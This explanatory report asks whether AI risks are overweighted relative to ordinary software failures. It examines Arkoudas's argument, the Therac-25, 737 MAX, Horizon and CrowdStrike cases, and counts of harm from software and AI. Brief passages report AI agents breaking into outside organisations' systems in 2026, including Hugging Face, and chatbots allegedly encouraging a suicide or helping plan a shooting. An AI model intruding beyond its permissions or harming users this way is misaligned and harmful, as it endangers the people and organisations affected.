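# Are AI Risks Given Too Much Weight Compared with Ordinary Software Failures?

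## What does it mean to say that AI risks are given too much weight?

Conventional software follows instructions that people wrote, such as a rule to push an aircraft's nose down if a sensor reads above a certain value. An AI system gets most of its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a design and train it on a very large number of examples, which produces a program whose working rules nobody wrote. Both kinds of program fail, and the failures sometimes kill people. Over the past decade, governments, companies and campaign groups have drawn up hundreds of bills and codes of principle for AI. A number of computer scientists and social critics think this concern is far greater than the danger justifies. Some of them point to conventional software, which has been in use for much longer and has done a great deal of damage. Their opponents answer that AI is changing fast and nobody yet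 knows what it can do.

A software error is a fault in a program's code, specification or configuration that makes it behave in ways its makers did not intend. A program that correctly implements a bad specification therefore still contains an error. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills very many people or does comparable damage. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

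### Arkoudas's puzzle

In *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, an essay from the summer of 2024, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas finds it puzzling that AI has drawn more demand for regulation than ordinary software failures have. He lists software failures going back to the 1980s, including the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and the North American blackout of 2003, which contributed to nearly 100 deaths. He also cites an estimate that poor software quality costs the United States at least $2.41 trillion. He compares these with what generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had done by the time he wrote. A chatbot had invented false information about a radio host in Georgia, an image generator had drawn Black Vikings, and some writers and artists had sued over copyright. The software disasters, he writes, had never produced a collective outcry for regulation,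 but 86 civil and human rights organisations had urged Congress to act on AI, and American states had introduced 211 AI bills in January 2024 alone.

Arkoudas's clearest case of alarm without harm is the Apple credit card. In November 2019 a software developer complained on Twitter that the card's algorithm had treated his wife worse than him, and within two days New York regulators had taken up the matter. Their investigation, which included a regression analysis of 400,000 applications, found no discrimination by sex. Arkoudas concludes from cases like this that anyone who accuses an algorithm of bias should first ask "compared to what?", since the usual alternative is a human loan officer or recruiter with biases of his own. The rule is a good one, but he applies it only to AI. He subtracts the harm people would have done in AI's place, but he doesn't credit conventional software with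 the accidents that flight computers and medical machines prevent.

The comparison needs care for other reasons too. The software column covers some four decades and most of the economy, while the generative AI column covers systems that the public had used for less than two years. These totals do not give a rate of harm per use. Arkoudas concedes in one footnote that the 737 Max software "wasn't exactly buggy" (its designers had specified it badly, which still makes it a software error in the sense above), and in another that some software failures did provoke an outcry, though a much weaker one. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, the fourth essay of the series, he also accepts that aviation, nuclear and medical regulators already oversee the most important programs in their fields. That oversight may partly explain why software failures provoke less outcry.

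One entry on the list, unlike the others, is there only because of the harm that could have followed. In 1983, Soviet warning software reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty suspected a computer error and did not pass the report to his superiors, and nobody died. A reader who agrees that this episode belongs on the list has already accepted that a harm that never happened can deserve some weight.

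### Four claims

To overweight a risk is to give it more attention, money or law than the harm this prevents can justify, compared with other uses of the same resources. People who think that the world overweights AI may mean any of the following:

- Attention to AI is out of proportion to the harm that AI has done so far (the past-harm claim).
- It is out of proportion to the harm that AI can be expected to do (the future-harm claim).
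- It takes attention or money away from other risks (the crowding-out claim).
- "AI" is the wrong category for lawmakers to use (the category claim).

Taken alone, Arkoudas's puzzle supports the past-harm claim. Testing that claim means counting deaths, injuries and losses, preferably per use, and comparing them with some measure of attention, such as bills, budgets or news coverage. But the claim can be true without the attention being a mistake. Before its first accident, a new type of nuclear reactor has hurt nobody, yet inspectors watch it closely. The damage a meltdown could do justifies the inspections, a levy on the operator pays for them, and "nuclear reactor" is a workable legal category. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives nuclear safety as an example of rules that need to be specific to a technology.

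The future-harm claim needs a forecast, usually of expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths, for example, counts as ten deaths. Evidence for the forecast includes tests of what AI systems can do, trends and near misses. The claim would hold by itself if a machine killed hundreds of people before its makers withdrew it, and a well-funded inquiry followed that took nothing from other work. The inquiry would be in proportion to the past deaths but far out of proportion to any future ones. The forecast also has to estimate the harm that would occur without precautions, because otherwise every precaution that worked would look like a waste. Critics of AI regulation often count the benefits of AI as well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes one of them, McGinnis, who contrasts the certainty of large benefits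 from AI with the lack of any consensus that it poses an existential risk. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the benefits of future AI are also a forecast.

Crowding out occurs when attention to AI causes other risks to get less attention, which can happen even if AI deserves all the attention it gets. For example, a safety agency with twelve inspectors might move four of them to AI for good reasons and let its checks on medical devices lapse. Conversely, if donors fund AI safety with money they would otherwise have spent on themselves, AI could receive far too much money without any other risk losing out. The useful evidence is what happened to budgets, staff and legislative time elsewhere when attention to AI rose, and what would have happened to them otherwise. Counting articles on each subject can't settle the question.

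The meaning of the claim also depends on what the critic thinks attention to AI risks is crowding out. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) divides AI risks into observable and speculative ones and argues that the speculative ones divert policy attention and funding. In the autumn of 2026, after a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, the British magazine Prospect quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, making a similar argument that rules built around a "future fantasy" neglect the technology already in use. Both complaints are about neglect of AI's present harms, such as bias and lost jobs, rather than ordinary software bugs. Arkoudas fits poorly with these critics because he considers most of the worry about present harms exaggerated too. The distinction between observable and speculative risks is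 also hard to maintain, since the observable risks in *Humanity in the Age of AI* include more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is itself a prediction.

Someone can hold the category claim without thinking AI is safe. Suppose AI systems had killed people in cars, hospitals and power stations in numbers that fully matched the public's concern, and were likely to keep doing so. It might still be best to leave each problem to that field's regulator, who could act whether or not the faulty program had learned from data. The claim depends on whether rules written for each use would miss something. As a test, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* proposes that lawmakers write rules for a technology only where technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and where the benefits of such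 rules exceed their harms.

Critics often make several of these claims together. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. They hold that this fear distracts from concrete harms, and that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the term has no single, bounded meaning. The first and last of these claims are in some tension, because judging that outrage exceeds the harm of AI requires estimating that harm, which requires "AI" to refer to something definite. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that AI companies' own executives spread the fear because a product that could end civilisation sounds valuable. That may well be true of some executives, but their motives don't change the probability of disaster.

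### Why the larger risk may be the worse place for the money

Even with a perfect table of harms, we would not know where to spend more money, because we would also need to know how much harm the extra money would prevent. Suppose that in some country faults in hospital pump software kill 400 people a year, and faults in home boiler controllers kill 20. The health ministry already spends $200 million a year on the pumps and has dealt with the common faults. Another million would pay for a search for rare ones and save one life a year. Nobody has spent anything on the boilers, and a million would pay for a letter to every owner and a free replacement part, saving eight lives a year. The next million would therefore save eight times as many lives if the ministry spent it on the boilers, even though pump faults kill twenty times as many people.

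Economists call the harm that the next unit of money or effort prevents its marginal benefit, and it changes as money is spent. Once every boiler owner has the new part, the pumps may well be the better use of money again.

The amount of harm a problem could cause doesn't show how much good more spending on it would do. A long list of software disasters does not show that conventional software should get the next million, because engineers and regulators have worked on it for decades and may already have made the cheap improvements. They may also have missed some, which someone would have to check. People who fear extinction likewise need to show more than how bad it would be, because spending money to prevent it won't help if nobody knows of a measure that makes it less likely.

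*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. By marginal risks he means the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Knowing how much danger AI adds would not settle how much to spend on reducing it, because AI could add a great deal of danger that no affordable measure would reduce, or a little that a cheap one would remove.

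### An older complaint

The comparison between AI risks and ordinary bugs predates the current chatbots. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, Alan Bundy (2017) wrote that AI systems are "by no means unique in having bugs or limited expertise". He pointed out that any computer system in a critical setting can do harm, which is why the field cares about correct programs. He thought AI was unique in how people misjudge it. They assume that a program that beats every human at the board game Go must be clever at other things, so they use AI for tasks at which it is incompetent. Bundy saw a threat from machines that are too dumb, and he complained that talk of superhuman intelligence obscured it.

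Bundy held some of the four claims without the others. He thought the fear of superintelligence was misplaced and hid a real problem. But he also wanted AI designers in particular to have a duty to make their systems warn users of the systems' limits, which is hard to reconcile with the category claim. He also accepted one route to catastrophe, in which a dumb machine with authority to launch weapons of mass destruction starts a nuclear war because of a false alarm. He and other computer scientists had opposed the American missile defence plan of 1983 for this reason.

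A reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that four narrow systems, including a chess program and a self-driving car, could not show that AI was harmless. Bundy replied that people who extrapolate from such successes create real danger to humans, "but not to humanity". His premise that AI systems are narrow fits current systems poorly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, deals almost entirely with general-purpose systems, which use the same underlying model to write, program and answer scientific questions. But the report also finds these systems "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, so Bundy's warning about misplaced trust holds up better than his reassurance about humanity.

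Official opinion agreed with him in those years. Arkoudas cites a 2016 White House report which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. But by 2023, prominent AI researchers were signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Arkoudas attributes the change largely to the release of ChatGPT, which made human-like AI seem plausible to the public, and to news media that depend on alarming stories.

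### The case against judging by the record

The main reply is that past harm is a poor guide to a technology whose abilities are changing fast. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986; its good record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. AI's record is also limited because the systems themselves keep changing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Last year's harm was therefore caused by weaker systems, and the record of it is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

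Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early on AI risks, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments can ease it by accepting more kinds of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as evidence alongside harms already observed.

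The reply is that little follows from the past-harm claim, not that the claim is false. It is weaker against the future-harm claim than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a record that is a poor guide to the future is not evidence that the future will be bad. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published within weeks of Arkoudas's essays, Yoshua Bengio goes further and argues that uncertainty about stakes this large is itself a reason for precaution. Arkoudas thinks that "better safe than sorry" gets its persuasive force from science fiction. He lists earlier panics, including fears that railway passengers would melt at 50 miles an hour and that telephones would attract lightning. Casper and colleagues list opposite cases, including tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules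 that turned out to be necessary. Both lists are selective, so neither shows how often early alarms about new technologies prove right.

Arkoudas's own tally is also out of date. The first essay appeared on 17 June 2024 and the fourth on 19 July, two years before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Luccioni and LaCroix wrote after the best known of these, the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and still think the fear is out of proportion to the harm. They may be right, but Arkoudas's tally can no longer show this, because it ends with invented facts and Black Vikings.

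## How much harm has conventional software done?

Arkoudas's list of software disasters mixes official findings with press reports, and several entries need correcting before they are added up. The entry on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams, rests on solid evidence. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987.

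### Four failures

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, produced X-rays by firing a very strong electron beam at a metal target. For treatment with electrons, it moved the target away and used a beam about a hundred times weaker. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program failed to register a change made in that time. The screen showed the correct prescription, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength with no target in its path. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads. Later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died within months.

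The same error killed another patient at Tyler three weeks later. In January 1987 a different error fatally overdosed a man in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a check on the turntable's position whenever a counter with a maximum of 255 rolled over to zero.

The older Therac-20 contained the error that caused the Tyler deaths, but Leveson and Turner note that it also had hardware interlocks, physical safety devices that limited the damage. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. It was also slow to accept that the machine was at fault. Leveson and Turner found that nobody acknowledged an earlier overdose at Yakima, in December 1985, as a malfunction until after investigators understood the later accidents. At least three patients died from their overdoses. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems*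 (2007) puts the deaths at "more than five", which would mean that all six overdosed patients died, but some survived.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed far more people. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these could push the nose up too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down if a sensor showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian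 Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died in the crash.

Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, caused its harm through the courts. The Post Office required subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and Horizon's figures. Some of these shortfalls were false. One bug, which came to light at a Scottish branch in 2015, recorded a cash transfer again each time the user pressed Enter on a frozen screen, so a transfer of £8,000 produced an apparent shortfall of £24,000. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could alter branch accounts remotely.

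British courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that involved Horizon data, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report (July 2025), by its chair, Wyn Williams. The figure of 540 in *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter that lists well-known software failures, is too low. Some of those convicted went to prison. Many subpostmasters who never faced charges paid the Post Office money they did not owe, and some went bankrupt. Williams also recorded at least 13 suicides that families or the Post Office connected with the scandal. He could not definitively establish that the scandal caused them, but he considered it a real possibility.

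On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, though CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the update contained a rule that compared 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the twenty-first from memory outside the valid range. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the last item. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

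Airlines cancelled thousands of flights during the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix, a firm that analyses outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe from outside, but CrowdStrike disputed their method. Nobody has tied a particular death to the outage, though a death that followed a delayed scan or operation would be hard to trace to it.

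On 20 October 2025, two copies of an Amazon Web Services program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other, and one deleted the addresses of a central database service. Banks, apps and government sites that depended on Amazon's data centres in Virginia failed for much of the day. Ten days later, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version, and in late November it told airlines to correct some 6,000 aircraft. For most, the fix was to reinstall the previous version, which took a few hours.

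### How much of the harm belongs to the code?

The bad specification of MCAS was only part of what went wrong. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds, yet it had left MCAS out of their manual. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor. The aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before. On that flight, a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely.

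A congressional inquiry in 2020 found that Boeing's managers had withheld information about MCAS and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left too much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. The managers also had a financial reason to play down any new system, because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each high reading, which programmers could have made it do from the start if someone had asked.

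There is no correct way to divide the 346 deaths among these causes. A second sensor reading would probably have prevented all of them, and so might a regulator who had asked what happens when one sensor fails. A competent repair would have prevented the Lion Air crash. If we attribute to each cause every death that fixing it could have prevented, the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. A software error was a necessary cause of all 346 deaths but the sole cause of none. An analyst could defensibly count either 346 deaths or zero, provided that they apply the same rule to AI systems, whose failures also involve managers, users and regulators.

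With Horizon, human decisions account for even more of the harm. At a company that looked into the errors, the same bugs would have led to complaints and corrected accounts. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own cases, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Court of Appeal did not quash the first large group of convictions until April 2021. But the software also contributed to the harm, because it produced false figures in branches all over the country, and each subpostmaster who complained could be told that nobody else had the problem. It is also hard to separate the harm done by software from the harm done by human decisions in Australia's Robodebt scheme,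 which used an automated calculation to demand welfare repayments that people did not owe.

Blaming operators can also hide software's part in an accident. In Panama in 2001, radiotherapy patients received overdoses after staff entered data in a form that the treatment-planning program could not handle. The program accepted the data without a warning, which the National Research Council calls an egregious design flaw, but prosecutors took the staff to court for criminal negligence. The Council's committee found the same pattern in aviation, where investigators had blamed pilots for wrong commands that researchers attributed to confusing automation. Accidents recorded as "operator error" may therefore include many that involved badly designed programs.

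Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a software error alone, as most accounts did, because the manufacturer had corrected individual flaws without making the machine safe. They argue that complex software will always contain another bug, so safety depends on the whole system around it. The industry seems to have learned only part of this. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

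### Three entries that shrink

Arkoudas writes that software bugs made Toyota recall millions of vehicles for unintended acceleration, and that the New York Times had linked the problem to at least 93 deaths by 2010. The link to those deaths was an allegation, and Toyota's main recalls were for accelerator pedals that could stick and floor mats that could trap them. In the best-known crash, near San Diego in August 2009, four people died in a Lexus whose accelerator had caught on a mat made for another model.

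The US road safety agency asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause of sudden acceleration in Toyotas. In February 2011, after ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the dangerous cases, though they could not prove the software safe. The agency also examined data recorders from 58 crashes that drivers had blamed on sudden acceleration. More than half showed no braking at all, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a crash that had killed one woman, after experts testified to serious defects in the car's code. A cautious list of deaths caused by software would include hers as disputed and leave out the others blamed on sudden acceleration.

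The Patriot failure of 25 February 1991 needs a different correction. An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Arkoudas writes that a bug in the Patriot, the system meant to shoot such missiles down, killed them. The Scud killed them, and the bug let it through. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and a computer cannot store one tenth exactly in binary, so each count introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds:

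3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. According to *Software Horror Stories*, an online list of bugs, the specification had called for tracking aircraft for 14 hours at a stretch, and corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

The error probably caused fewer than 28 deaths, because even a working Patriot might not have stopped the missile. The US Army claimed success in more than 70 per cent of engagements over Saudi Arabia. Multiplying the 28 deaths by that rate gives an expected toll from the error of about 20. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements, which gives an expected toll of two or three. The Patriot's true success rate may have been higher than 9 per cent,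 because many engagements left little evidence either way.

In the North American blackout of 2003, an alarm program at an Ohio power company stopped working, and operators did not see that their lines were failing. The lines had sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. The National Research Council calls the role of software complicated, though its committee thought a correct early warning could have contained the failure. Unlike the toll of 346, the blackout's toll of nearly 100 comes mostly from a statistical estimate that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City, so there is no list of victims whose cases anyone could check.

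### Attempts at a count

Famous cases are a poor sample of computer failures. Most failures injure nobody, and they become public only when they are of general interest, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist, moderated a forum on computer risks for decades. His index of reported failures (Neumann, 2015) is very useful for finding examples, but it cannot show how many other failures there were.

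In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count the accidental deaths up to the end of 1992 in which a digital computer had played a part. He searched such collections and other records, and sorted the deaths into those involving physical faults, software errors and failures in the interaction between people and computers. He arrived at about 1,100 deaths worldwide, give or take 1,000. According to an outline by the Korean blogger yabrielus (2018), the paper covers deaths in medicine, aviation, war and automated factories, and MacKenzie conceded that his data were inadequate.

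About nine in ten of the deaths MacKenzie counted fell under human-computer interaction. They include the 290 people on an Iranian airliner that the American warship Vincennes shot down in 1988, after its crew misread their displays. Only 3 per cent, or roughly 33 deaths, fell under software error. Most of those were the 28 deaths from the missile strike at Dhahran, so the figure depends largely on how one classifies that strike. MacKenzie also defined software error more narrowly than this report does, since our definition includes bad specifications. The National Research Council cites the 3 per cent as evidence that bugs in the popular sense are a small part of the problem. Its committee attributed the largest class of failures to mistakes in working out what a program should do, and the next largest to poor design for human users.

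Some reviewers criticized MacKenzie's study. Laithwaite, in *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, gives its total as fewer than 2,000 deaths, and considers the point that computers had not been a major cause of death too obvious to be worthy of the book in which the study reappeared. Martin thought the study's scope was narrow because it left out deaths in the manufacture of computers.

Nobody seems to have produced a comparable worldwide count since, partly because no agency had the job of recording fatal accidents due to software when Jackson wrote *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*. American road safety officials, he points out, keep records of every fatal accident, then about 40,000 a year, and of how particular vehicle models perform in crashes. AI incidents do have public databases, though these have their own problems. Software failures also leave little physical evidence, because running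 a program rarely changes it, and often only the manufacturer has the logs and design documents that would show what happened. Even the Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software remains partial.

Medical devices are probably the largest gap. The National Research Council reports that a database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded almost 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from device failures between 1985 and 2005, with no breakdown of how many involved software. A separate FDA study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 attributed 242, or 7.7 per cent, to faulty software. Most of those faults were introduced by later changes to the program. Applying that share to the 30,000 deaths would give about 2,300, but this is a very loose guess,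 because a recall may follow no deaths or many, and the deaths cover a longer period than the recalls. The 30,000 may also be too low because of under-reporting. Congress's auditors once surveyed more than 1,000 device failures and found that the FDA had received reports of 1 per cent of them.

### The $2.41 trillion

The $2.41 trillion that Arkoudas cites is nearly a tenth of American economic output in 2022. Herb Krasner, a retired professor of software engineering, produced the estimate that year for the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry body. Synopsys, which then sold tools for finding faults in code, sponsored the work. The sponsorship is a reason to look at what went into the total, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

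Krasner estimated the cost of poor software quality, which is much broader than damage from bugs. He included losses to criminals who exploit weak software, money spent on failed development projects, and the cost of keeping old systems running. Some of the money stolen is a transfer from one person to another, and better software would not have prevented all of the thefts. Projects often fail because customers change their minds or managers set impossible deadlines. The statistics on failed projects are also weak. The National Research Council compared two surveys, which found project success rates of 28 and 12.7 per cent, and complained that few such surveys publish their definitions, methods or raw data.

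Krasner also estimated the country's "technical debt", the cost of tidying up code that programmers wrote in a hurry, at about $1.52 trillion. Most of that is for future work that companies may never choose to do. He made his estimates largely by scaling up other people's figures, so any errors in those figures carry over. He also implicitly compares existing software with software that has no quality problems, which no amount of spending would produce.

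An older, narrower study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, from 2002, estimated that inadequate software testing cost the economy $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of output, and that feasible improvements in testing could save $22.2 billion of that. The researchers surveyed software developers and users in manufacturing and finance, then extrapolated to the whole economy. Extrapolating from two industries is questionable, and the figures are old, but the researchers did try to separate achievable savings from the total cost.

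### A plausible range

The table lists the deaths mentioned so far that probably would not have happened without a software error, in the broad sense, along with two cases from the National Research Council. In 1997, a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill in Guam when the system that should have warned controllers of its low altitude was wrongly configured. In Afghanistan, a soldier changed the battery in a GPS device, which reset the target coordinates to his own position, and he then sent those coordinates for an air strike.

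| Case | Deaths | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Forced the nose down on one false reading |
| Guam air crash, 1997 | more than 200 | Gave no low-altitude warning |
| North American blackout, 2003 | about 90 (statistical) | Alarm failed, so operators did not act |
| Dhahran, 1991 | up to 28 | Missed an incoming missile |
| Panama radiotherapy, 2001 | at least 5 | Accepted invalid data and miscalculated doses |
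| Therac-25, 1985–87 | at least 3 | Fired the beam at the wrong strength |
| Afghanistan air strike | 3 | Replaced the target with the user's position |

These deaths add up to nearly 700. In about half of them, the software only failed to prevent a harm that had begun elsewhere. Leaving those out gives about 360, nearly all from the 737 MAX. A high estimate is about 4,000, the sum of MacKenzie's 1,100 for the years to 1992, the later cases in the table, and the loose guess of 2,300 for medical devices. A plausible range for four decades is therefore from some 350 deaths to several thousand, though it could be higher if more deaths in hospitals are hidden than the recall figures suggest. Even 4,000 is roughly the number of people who died on American roads in five weeks when Jackson wrote.

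Losses from individual failures give a minimum for the financial harm. CrowdStrike's update cost large American companies perhaps $5.4 billion, and Boeing put the cost of the MAX's grounding at more than $18 billion in early 2020. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost about $460 million in under an hour in 2012. The annual total is much less certain. If testing failures still cost 0.6 per cent of American output, the figure today would be under $200 billion. A reasonable estimate for the United States is tens to low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and there is little evidence for estimates in the trillions.

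Nobody knows how many hours of dangerous work software performs, so neither range can be turned into a rate. The ranges also don't subtract the deaths that software prevents. The National Research Council credits ground-proximity warnings with helping to prevent the type of accident that causes most deaths in commercial jets, and cites an estimate that 98,000 American patients a year died from preventable medical errors, many of which better software could catch. The ranges cover only part of the harm from Horizon. Compensation counts as money, and some of the suicides might count as deaths, but neither range includes the approximately 1,000 convictions.

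## How much harm has AI done so far, and how well is it counted?

AI has a much shorter history of harm than conventional software, but more people are trying to record it. Researchers, journalists and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect reports of AI failures every day. They have thousands of entries but very few firm totals. Automated driving is the main exception, because companies know how far their cars have driven and American regulators require them to report crashes.

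### Deaths

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 they had driven more than 220 million miles, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about three for the taxis and about 50 for human drivers.

The figures are Waymo's own, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. The taxis also keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. 220 million miles is too short a distance to draw strong conclusions about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so at that rate, chance alone could produce anything from no deaths to five or six over Waymo's distance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is sensible for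 a comparison with human drivers but can mislead in a list of deaths. In January 2025, for example, someone died in San Francisco when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. One of them was an empty Waymo taxi, which was involved in the death but did not cause it.

Systems that share the driving with a person have a worse record. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In April 2024 the US road safety agency reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. It also found that Tesla did not learn of every crash, so the true number may be higher. Tesla's published mileage figures for Autopilot don't allow a fair comparison with ordinary driving, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

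The deaths that families blame on chatbots are much harder to count. In the best-known lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 cases that the AI Incident Database, an open collection of reported AI harms, added between May and July 2026. Eleven concern chatbots and similar risks, and five of those involve deaths. The five include the suicide of a web developer in Montreal, a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan, and a homicide in Maine by a man whose delusions reportedly involved ChatGPT. All of these are allegations or press reports. In another, someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about hiding bodies before and after two students were killed in Florida, which does not suggest that the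 chatbot caused the killings.

Public allegations that chatbots contributed to suicides seem to involve tens of deaths rather than thousands. Even a complete list of these deaths would not show chatbots' overall effect on suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will die whatever a chatbot writes, and a chatbot may persuade others to get help. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use chatbots.

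One entry in Atherton's list, a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, could change the total considerably. An AI targeting system was reportedly implicated in the strike. If investigators confirm this, someone will still have to decide how to classify the deaths. MacKenzie faced the same problem with the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

### Fraud, wrongful decisions and cyberattacks

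Scams and impersonation form the largest group in Atherton's list, with 27 entries. A retired person in Ontario reportedly lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of the Canadian prime minister, and a man in Somerset lost £140,000 to a similar one. In the largest well-documented theft, which is older, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million in early 2024 to fraudsters who had imitated his colleagues on a video call. These cases show that AI helps criminals steal, but not how much it adds to fraud. Another entry links a supposedly AI-powered platform to scam networks with $75 million in proceeds, and some of those networks would surely have stolen money without it.

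Mistaken decisions about people are also well documented in individual cases. Atherton's list includes two people, in Maryland and Florida, whom police allegedly arrested because facial recognition software matched them to someone else. It also includes more than 8,000 users whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned over harmless images. The most serious case is probably the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of families. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning program to help choose which claims to check. As with Horizon, harsh rules and officials who did not listen caused much of the harm, so only part of it can be attributed to the program.

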